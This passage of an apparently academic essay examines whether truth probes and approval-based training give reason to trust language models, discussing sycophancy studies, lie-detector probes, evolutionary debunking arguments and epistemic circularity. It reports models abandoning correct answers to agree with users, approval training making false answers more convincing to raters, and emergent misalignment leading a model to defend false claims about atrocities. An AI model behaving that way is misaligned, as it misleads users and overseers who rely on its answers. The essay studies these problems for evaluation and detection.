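A probe that detects truth should work on sycophantic answers without special training. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama-3.3-70B, one of the models Pandey studied. They trained probes on five kinds of statements: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but their AUROC on sycophantic answers was only about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

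Part of this failure seems to come from the later stages of training. Probes trained on ordinary truths reached 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the pretrained versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. This is the most direct evidence that post-training changes the internal record as well as the answers. The record was still there, since a probe trained on every kind of example, including the sycophantic ones, did well on all of them. But a developer who fitted a detector to ordinary facts and relied on it to catch sycophantic answers would miss most of them.

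Another possible explanation is that the model was sometimes persuaded rather than lying. Ying and colleagues first asked the model a science question, then asked again with a user who claimed relevant expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and stated an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. But an expert's opinion is evidence, and if it persuaded the model, the model's activations should mark the new answer as true. A truth probe would then be correct not to flag it as false. A mixture of persuaded answers and answers given only to agree with the user could produce a score near chance.

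### What else a truth probe might read

Researchers have doubted truth probes almost since the first ones appeared. In 2023 Levinstein and Herrmann re-examined a lie detector by Azaria and Mitchell that had done very well on simple test statements, none of which contained a negation. According to Herrmann and Levinstein's later summary, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once they added sentences like "Penguins cannot fly", even after they trained the probe on some other negated sentences. The probe had found a property that correlates with truth only in affirmative sentences. A rival method by Burns and colleagues didn't need labels, because it looked for a reading that gave opposite answers for a statement and its negation. It also failed, because many properties besides truth behave that way.

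The failures led Herrmann and Levinstein to propose four standards for calling an internal state a belief, each of which a state can meet to some degree:

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right about settled facts that the model should have learnt.
- *Coherence*: it gives rephrasings the same verdict and negations the opposite one, and it also covers combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
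- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading it works for every subject.
- *Use*: the model relies on it, as people rely on beliefs, to decide what to output.

Newer probes meet some of these standards better, but they still have trouble with uniformity and use. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that the truth direction for affirmative sentences is closer to the general one in more capable models. However, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that a probe can fall to chance on familiar facts if judging the statement requires counting more than two items in a list. And when Ying and colleagues pushed activations along the direction that worked best across all subjects, the model became slightly worse at favouring correct answers, though directions specific to one subject helped. The model may not rely on the most general truth direction, even though researchers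 can read it.

A probe might also detect how the model is treating an answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that such signals mainly show whether a model is recalling stored information, which can happen with false answers too. In *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026), the probe seemed to track the model's commitment to its answer. Tran fitted the probe to Qwen2.5-7B's first answers, then applied it unchanged after the user asked for the answer again. The model repeated a wrong answer on 80 questions, and the probe's score rose on 79 of them. The score also rose when the model switched to the right answer. If the probe tracked truth, its score should have risen only when the model switched. On new questions, the pattern held for Qwen2.5-7B and had some support from Llama-3-8B, but it did not hold for four other models.

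Common opinion is the hardest alternative to truth to rule out, because the two nearly coincide on the settled facts that researchers use. An internal record of common opinion could meet all four standards fairly well. It would be right about most settled facts, treat most negations properly and cover every subject, and training on human text and human ratings would favor its use. A researcher whose probe found this record would have mistaken the simulator in the vault example for the translator.

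### Separating truth from common opinion

To tell whether a probe tracks truth or common opinion, a researcher can test it on statements where the two differ. She could fit the probe on statements that are either true and widely believed or false and widely rejected, then test it on pairs that each contain a true statement most people reject and a false one most people accept, such as "Bats are blind." On these pairs, a probe that tracked truth would have an AUROC near 1, while one that tracked common opinion would have an AUROC near 0. She would also need separate evidence that the model had learnt the facts, such as its answers to a zoology exam, because a low AUROC might otherwise only mean that the model had learnt the popular mistake.

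*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) scored probes in this way, but with invented characters. The models answered correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and made errors when it mentioned Bob. The researchers trained a probe to predict Alice's answers and scored it only on examples where Alice and Bob disagreed. The probe recovered the truth to a significant extent even when the prompt mentioned Bob. However, the researchers deliberately added Bob's errors to the models, and a model may store them differently from a misconception that runs through its whole training text.

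Lie-detection research often excludes the questions needed for this test. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as the answer it gives consistently, over five attempts, when acting as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. It then discards every question on which that answer is false. This makes sense for testing whether a detector can recover something the model readily says in other circumstances, but it also removes any question on which approval training has taught the assistant to repeat a popular mistake.

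The closest existing test uses opinions from the past. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin. They compared false claims that people of the time accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, with false claims on the same topics that those people would have rejected. Both sets of claims are false, and only the character's opinion varies. Role-playing lowered the probe's scores less for the accepted claims than for the rejected ones, so the character's opinion did affect the scores.

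Most kinds of role-play had little effect on the accepted falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues scored statements on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on answers in character raised the accepted falsehoods' scores by only 0.05, although the model now played its part convincingly. A more thorough method, which also trained the model on descriptions of itself as the character, raised them by 0.12. The largest change came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. It raised the scores of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended its false claims 56% of the time when challenged. Training can therefore distort a model's internal record of what is true, and some methods do so far more than others. None of these methods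 rewarded the model for pleasing users.

One result supports the sceptic's view. The accepted falsehoods scored 0.43 after the simpler fine-tuning, which had added only 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 beforehand, well above the average false statement. The probe may partly measure what people have believed, or claims about the aether may just be unlike the plainly false statements that define zero on the scale.

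Nobody seems to have published the same test for misconceptions that are common today. That test would be more useful, because a model's training text usually describes the aether as an abandoned idea but often presents today's misconceptions as fact, and raters may also have approved of them.

### Beliefs inferred from choices

If probes are this hard to interpret, behaviour may be a better guide. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) infer what a model believes from its choices, as an economist would with a person, without examining its activations. They ask whether a single number can predict how the model responds to many requests about the same case.

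The study used 500 cases from each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments with unknown results. For each case the model gave 16 responses, some of them probability estimates and others decisions or bets. A bet that wins two points if an event happens and loses one if it doesn't is worth taking when the event's probability is above one third. The same threshold applies to testing for kidney disease if missing a case is twice as bad as an unnecessary test. A model with a belief of 0.25 should refuse that bet but accept one that pays four to one, where the threshold is 0.2.

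Smolin and Wilder allow for some inconsistency. If *z* is the model's degree of belief, the probability that it chooses to act on request *j* is given by

> log odds of acting = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* · (log odds of *z*)

where α*ⱼ* and β*ⱼ* are fitted separately for each request and β*ⱼ* is positive, so a stronger belief always makes acting more likely. They infer *z* from some of a model's responses and use it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order about 80–95% of the time. Simply asking for a probability recovered over 90% of this predictive power in the best models. Weaker models were much less consistent, and often wanted better odds before acting if the request described the decision as a bet.

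This is good evidence that capable models' responses depend on something that works like a belief, which is roughly what the standards of coherence and use require. It doesn't show what the belief tracks, because a model that always relied on common opinion could bet on that opinion with perfect consistency. The inferred belief also isn't always fixed. In two models that reasoned in writing before answering, about half the variation in the probabilities they gave for the same case depended on which line of reasoning they produced.

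The prompts also didn't include a user with an opinion to please, but a researcher could add one. Suppose the user insists that a certain player isn't the werewolf. If the model lowers its stated probability but still votes against that player and accepts the same bets as before, no single probability will fit all its responses, and the user will have changed only what the model says. If the votes and bets change too, the user's opinion has changed whatever guides the model's choices. The researcher would then need to find out whether the user gave the model a good reason to change its mind, for instance by testing whether its responses change just as much when the user has no information about the game.

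## Does knowing how a system was trained give reason to trust it?

Most people who use a model can't inspect its activations, but they may know roughly how its developer trained it. The training seems to give them a reason to believe the model's answers if it strengthened those answers because they were true, but no reason if it would have strengthened them whether or not they were true. Philosophers have debated the same question about people, since natural selection did a lot to shape how people think. A *debunking argument* is an argument that a belief loses its support because its causes had nothing to do with its truth.

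### Debunking arguments about people

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, starts from values nearly everyone shares, such as the view that we owe more to our own children than to strangers. Ancestors who looked after their children left more descendants, so natural selection helps explain why people think this. If we had evolved more like lions, males might often feel called upon to kill other males' offspring, and Street expects our considered judgements would be different too.

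Street argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or right independently of anyone's attitudes. If natural selection shaped our values without any connection to these independent truths, our values could match them only by luck, as a boat drifting on wind and tides could reach Bermuda only by luck. A realist could answer that selection favoured ancestors who grasped what they really ought to do. Street replies that this is a scientific hypothesis and that a simpler one is available. Valuing their children led parents to protect them, which explains why the attitude spread, whether or not parents really ought to have it. Street concludes that we should give up realism, not that our values are mostly mistaken.

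Plantinga (2000), in *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, extends the doubt to beliefs of every kind. Selection acts on what animals do, and very different beliefs can lead to the same behaviour. In the outline of a lecture with the same title, Plantinga imagines a prehistoric man called Paul who runs away from a tiger. Paul would survive if he believed the tiger was dangerous, but also if he believed it was a cuddly cat he wanted to pet and that the best way to pet it was to run away.

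Plantinga infers that if God didn't guide evolution, the probability that our minds are reliable is either low or impossible to estimate. He thinks either would give us reason to doubt everything we believe, including that God didn't guide evolution. He admits that the case for a low probability is weak, so his argument depends heavily on the second possibility. Lee (2009), in *Does Plantinga's evolutionary argument against naturalism work?*, denies that being unable to estimate the probability leaves us with an unanswered reason for doubt.

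Both arguments are close to this one:

1. Selection explains why someone holds a belief.
2. Selection would have led her to hold it whether or not it was true.
3. If so, the fact that selection led her to hold it is no reason to think it true.
4. She has no other reason to think it true.
5. So she has no reason to think it true.

### The argument applied to approval

For a model trained on human ratings, the argument becomes:

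1. Training strengthened an answer because raters approved of it.
2. Raters would have approved of it whether or not it was true.
3. If so, the training gives no reason to think the answer true.
4. Nothing else gives a reason to think it true.
5. So we have no reason to think it true.

This doesn't show that the answer is false. Users also often have another reason to believe it, because pretraining may have made the answer likely before any rater read it. If the model learnt the length of the sunspot cycle from astronomers, that is a reason to believe its answer even though the raters didn't know astronomy. Their ignorance does matter if training on their ratings then pushed the model towards a different answer.

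One difficulty Plantinga raises for people doesn't apply to models. He describes a tribe who think that everything is a witch and who hold beliefs such as "this witch is good to eat". These beliefs are all false, but the tribe still eats the right plants. Raters read what a model writes, so they would rate down a model that called a mushroom a witch, even if its advice kept people alive. But unlike the tribe and the toad, raters don't have to eat what they choose, so they can approve bad advice without being harmed by it.

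### The vindicating reply

Wilkins and Griffiths, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, reply that for many beliefs the same kind of history supports trust. It does so when the truth of a class of beliefs is connected with evolutionary success, which makes it reasonable to accept the beliefs of that class that our evolved minds produce. They call this connection a "Milvian bridge", after the battle Constantine won in 312 AD, a victory that tradition credited to the truth of his Christian beliefs. They find no such bridge for religion, but they do find one for everyday matters, since an animal that acts as if there is water where there is none wastes its effort.

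Wilkins and Griffiths reject the idea that selection favours fitness *instead of* truth. Some frogs signal by waving a leg, which is silent and also works in noisy places. Biologists can ask which of these advantages explains the habit, and it is probably the second, because the habit evolved in species that live by loud, fast streams. But it makes no sense to ask whether selection favoured a signal that works in noise or one that increases fitness, since the signal increased fitness by working in noise. In the same way, an animal can survive by having true beliefs. Wilkins and Griffiths treat the errors that Stich emphasises as a trade-off for getting useful truths with few resources.

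This only partly answers Plantinga. Paul's belief keeps him away from tigers, but it would fail as soon as he wanted to pet a dog. The belief in witches wouldn't fail in that way, because it preserves every distinction the tribe acts on.

The reply also applies to models. Dismissing a model's correct answers because it only learnt to get high scores is like dismissing the frog's signal because it only increased fitness. If the model got its high scores by being right, so that false answers would have scored worse, its training history gives some reason to expect true answers.

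### Arithmetic, medical advice and moral questions

Whether false answers would have scored worse in training depends on the subject. In arithmetic, a checking program rejects wrong sums, and when the numbers in a problem change, so does the answer that earns the reward. Such training is therefore a good reason to trust a model on sums like those it was trained on.

The philosopher Jack Woods gives a different reason why elementary arithmetic and logic can resist debunking. To decide which explanation of our beliefs is best, we have to count and reason, so an argument that made us give up arithmetic would undermine its own premises. Schechter replies that good arguments sometimes do undermine their own premises, as proofs by contradiction do. He also thinks debunkers should question the nature of mathematics, not whether our sums are right. Even if Woods is right, his defence wouldn't apply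 to a model's arithmetic, because we can doubt the model's arithmetic and still use our own to state the doubt.

Medical advice is a mixed case. Suppose a woman asks whether she can stop taking a medicine that makes her dizzy. A rater who has never heard of the medicine may prefer the reassuring answer, while a rater who is a pharmacist may know that stopping suddenly is dangerous. Neither rater usually learns what happens to her, so her health doesn't affect the score directly. Shapira and colleagues list medicine among the fields where sycophancy can confirm unsafe beliefs.

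Approval can still be linked to truth indirectly. Wilkins and Griffiths defend science with this kind of link. Evolution didn't select people for being right about quantum physics, but people can justify the methods of physics by reasoning that evolution gives us no cause to distrust. Similarly, clinical trials measure what happens to patients, pharmacists learn from the trials, and a model can learn from the pharmacists' ratings or writing. The model's training history then supports trust where the trials are good and the raters know them, but much less where there is little evidence and one answer is more comforting.

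Moral questions are the hardest case for the vindicating reply. If there are moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes, the debunking argument applies twice, because evolution and upbringing influenced what raters approve of, and the raters' approval then influenced the model. We can apparently explain both steps without mentioning any independent moral truth.

Wilkins and Griffiths point out that a defender of morality can instead deny that moral beliefs have to match independent facts. If what is right depends on people's attitudes, as Street thinks, raters' attitudes might be evidence about it, though often poor evidence. Street describes one view of this kind, on which a person's reasons depend on the judgements she would keep after reflection. Those judgements may be quite unlike a rater's quick verdict on her problem. Moral advice also relies on ordinary facts, such as whether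 a new law would reduce poverty. A model's training may give reason to trust its account of those facts even if it doesn't support the moral conclusion.

### What approval is worth as evidence

Raters are often somewhat more likely to approve of true answers than false ones. Suppose that half of a model's answers are true, and that raters approve of 90% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones. The probability that an approved answer is true is then

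> (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

Approval has raised the probability from 50% to 60%. If training for approval makes the false answers more convincing, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiments, and raters now approve of, say, 85% of them, the same calculation gives about 51%.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Raters approve of true answers | 90% | 90% |
| Raters approve of false answers | 60% | 85% |
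| Probability that an approved answer is true | 60% | 51% |
| Probability that a rejected answer is true | 20% | 40% |

After training, raters approve more answers, but both their approvals and their rejections are weaker evidence of whether an answer is true. Before training, one approval multiplied the odds that an answer was true by 1.5 (0.9/0.6). Afterwards, it multiplies them by only about 1.06 (0.9/0.85). A developer would need about seven approvals from independent raters to learn as much as she used to learn from one. If the raters share a misconception, asking seven of them may add little.

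The model's answers have not necessarily become worse. If training also raised the share of true answers from 50% to 60%, about 61% of the approved answers would be true, slightly more than before. But nearly all of that figure would be due to the model's improvement, which the developer couldn't detect from the approval rate. To measure how often raters approve false answers, she needs some questions whose answers she knows independently.

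### Relying on our own judgement

The developer has to rely on somebody's judgement to know those answers or to say that a checker was sound, and that judgement has a history too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* calls an argument epistemically circular if it defends the reliability of a source of belief with premises from the same source, as when we confirm that our eyesight is good by looking at things. William Alston argued that we can't defend the reliability of perception, memory or reasoning in any other way. If this circularity made our trust in them worthless, we could know nothing.

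According to *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, the philosopher Katia Vavova argues that evolutionary debunking works only if it leads to scepticism about everything. Someone who demands support for moral beliefs that doesn't rely on any moral beliefs should presumably also demand support for perception that doesn't rely on perception.

Some circular arguments are worthless, however. Jonathan Vogel imagines a driver, Roxanne, who believes her fuel gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. Whenever it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and counts this as a correct reading. After many such readings she concludes that the gauge is reliable, but a broken gauge would have passed the same test. A developer makes Roxanne's mistake if she lets a model mark its own answers, or if she argues that her raters are reliable because the model they trained often agrees with them.

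Relying on our own judgement to test a source is harmless when we have no particular reason to doubt that judgement and the test could show that the source is wrong. Roxanne could check her fuel gauge by putting a dipstick in the tank. She would have to trust her eyes, but she has no reason to doubt them, and the dipstick could show that the gauge is wrong. Plantinga quotes the philosopher Thomas Reid's remark that it is ridiculous to ask a man whose honesty is in question whether he is honest. Plantinga thinks we are in that position with our own minds, because we have nothing else to check them with. But we can check a language model's sums with a calculator and its account of a medicine against clinical trials.

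We can even learn something from a doubtful source. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* condemns trusting a witness just because he says he is reliable, but defends critically using a rich body of his testimony to judge how reliable he is. For example, a long statement can contradict itself, unlike a bare claim to be honest. *What's the matter with epistemic circularity?* (2014) defends a qualified version of the claim that there is nothing especially wrong with using a questionable source to evaluate its own reliability. The problem may just be that we shouldn't trust a questionable source about anything.

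These defences help little with questions that raters can't settle. Suppose ten mathematicians approve a proof too long for any of them to check properly. We have a specific reason to doubt their verdicts, because persuasive errors have misled evaluators before, and asking ten more mathematicians with the same limitation can't answer that doubt. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article makes the general point that a circular argument can't restore trust in a source once we have reason to think it unreliable.

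The mathematicians may be able to solve this problem by translating the proof into a formal language and running a checking program short enough for them to inspect. They would still rely on their own judgement, but only about something they are good at judging. Street thinks moral realists have no equivalent method. People can examine one value only by relying on others. If selection distorted all of them, she thinks this would be like cleaning contaminated material with contaminated tools.

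### Varying the truth and the user separately

A more direct way to find out what a model's answers depend on is to change the truth and the user's wishes one at a time. Suppose that a prompt includes the leaflet for a medicine, and the user asks whether she can drink alcohol while taking it. Researchers write two versions of the leaflet, one listing alcohol as safe and one listing it as dangerous. They also write two versions of the user's message, one hoping for a drink and one hoping for an excuse to refuse. Here is how often an imaginary model might answer that alcohol is safe:

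| | User hopes it is safe | User hopes it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Leaflet lists alcohol as safe | 98% | 90% |
| Leaflet lists alcohol as dangerous | 40% | 10% |

A perfect truth-tracker would have 100% across the top row and 0% across the bottom, while a perfect approval-tracker would have 100% down the left column and 0% down the right. The imaginary model is much closer to the truth-tracker and gives the right answer about 85% of the time. But when alcohol is dangerous, the user's hopes shift its answers by 30 percentage points, and someone who wants a drink gets the wrong advice 40% of the time.

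*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) varies what the user says while the correct answer stays the same. The study selected multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly, even with the options reordered, and then added a user's wrong opinion. All three models changed their answers on a larger share of questions when the user gave the opinion over several rounds of conversation than in a single round. A question counted if any one of the wrong opinions changed the answer. The study therefore measured how many correct answers a user could change, which may be more than an ordinary user would change.

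A model that contradicted everyone would do well on a test in which every user was wrong. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* therefore also checked whether its instruction against sycophancy had unwanted effects when the user was right.

*SWAY* (2026) reverses the user's stance, from "I think maybe it's A" to "I think it's not A", and attributes any change in the answer to the framing, because the facts in the prompt stay the same. But a user who leans towards A may know something about the answer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) also gives models answers from a source that is correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, which is a useful comparison. If a question has two options, a source that is right half the time provides no information, and one that is right 20% of the time is evidence for the other option. A model that follows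 the user but ignores the source's accuracy isn't weighing evidence properly.

Liang and colleagues (2025) tested the other half in a simulated shop. They changed the product information while keeping the customer's wish the same, and RLHF more than halved the effect of that change.

Researchers can test whether a model's answers depend on the truth by changing the correct answer and checking whether the model's answer changes too. This is easy when the information comes from a leaflet they can rewrite. They can't change facts the model learnt in training, such as the length of the sunspot cycle, so they have to compare similar questions with different true answers, preferably including some that most people get wrong. On moral questions, they can vary the user's opinion and ordinary facts, such as whether someone made a promise under threat. But they can't change what is right while holding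 all the ordinary facts fixed, so part of the test is missing for moral questions, where the training history gives the least reason to trust the model.

### When a good record is enough

Plantinga compares our minds to an object like a radio that an explorer finds on a distant planet. It produces English sentences about things she can't check, such as whether Caesar ate eggs on the morning he crossed the Rubicon. Plantinga thinks she shouldn't believe it without investigating, because she doesn't know who made it or why. If she could compare a few hundred of its weather reports with the actual weather and nearly all were right, she could reasonably believe the next one without learning anything about the object's origin.

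Suppose a hospital tests an AI model on 1,000 questions chosen at random from those its nurses ask. Specialists answer the same questions without seeing the model's answers, and the model agrees with them 950 times. If the specialists are right, the hospital can expect the model to be right about 95% of the time on similar questions next month. Knowing that the developer used RLHF shouldn't change that estimate much, because the test already measured the combined effect of all the training.

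The training history still affects how the hospital should interpret the record. If the test questions and their answers were in the training data, the score may reflect memory and overstate how well the model will do on new questions. If the same specialists also rated answers during training, the model may have learnt their mistakes, and the test would count those mistakes as correct.

How the model was trained matters more when nurses start asking about something the test didn't cover, such as a new drug. As with the fact-checker, the hospital can't tell from a high score on settled questions whether the model has learnt to report what the evidence supports or what specialists believe. The hospital has some reason to think the model follows the evidence if the developer trained it on what happened to patients, and less if she trained it on specialists' ratings, but it can't be sure in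 either case.

But the hospital could use the training history to choose a further test. It could collect questions that specialists were getting wrong when they rated the model's answers and that later trials have settled. The training text would need to have contained enough evidence to work out the right answers. If the model still repeated the specialists' old mistakes on those questions, the hospital would have good reason not to extend its trust in the model to the new drug.
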